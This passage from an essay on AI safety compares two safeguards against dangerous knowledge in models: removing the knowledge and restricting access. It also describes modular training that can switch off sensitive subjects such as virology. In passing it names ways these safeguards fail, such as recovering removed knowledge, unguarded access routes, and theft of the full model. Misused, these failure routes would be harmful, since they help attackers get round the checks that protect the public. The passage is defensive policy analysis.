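Still, outsiders are more likely to find out that removal has failed than that an access control has. A researcher who recovers the knowledge can publish her method, and other people with access to the model can repeat it. An access control can fail for months without outsiders noticing if they can't reach the route where it fails.

A developer that hosts its model can both remove dangerous knowledge and control access, and each safeguard covers some of the other's failures. Someone who found an unguarded route would reach a model without the knowledge, and someone who restored the knowledge through a search tool would still have to get past the classifiers. If the developer has to choose which safeguard to improve, it could reasonably prefer removal when its main worry is theft by unskilled people or a configuration mistake, and access controls when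 attackers are likely to have good tools and data.

Roland and colleagues describe a way to combine the two without training several models. During training, they direct most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject into a separate module, which the developer can later switch off. In their experiment, one training run produced versions resembling five separately filtered models, using about a fifth of the computing power needed to train all five. A developer could give the public a version without the virology module and let vetted scientists use one that includes it.

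Outsiders could then retrain and test the public version, and the developer's claims about vetting and monitoring would matter mainly for a much smaller group of users. But the complete model would still be on the developer's servers, where a thief could steal it. Testing the public version also wouldn't show outsiders who had received the complete one.
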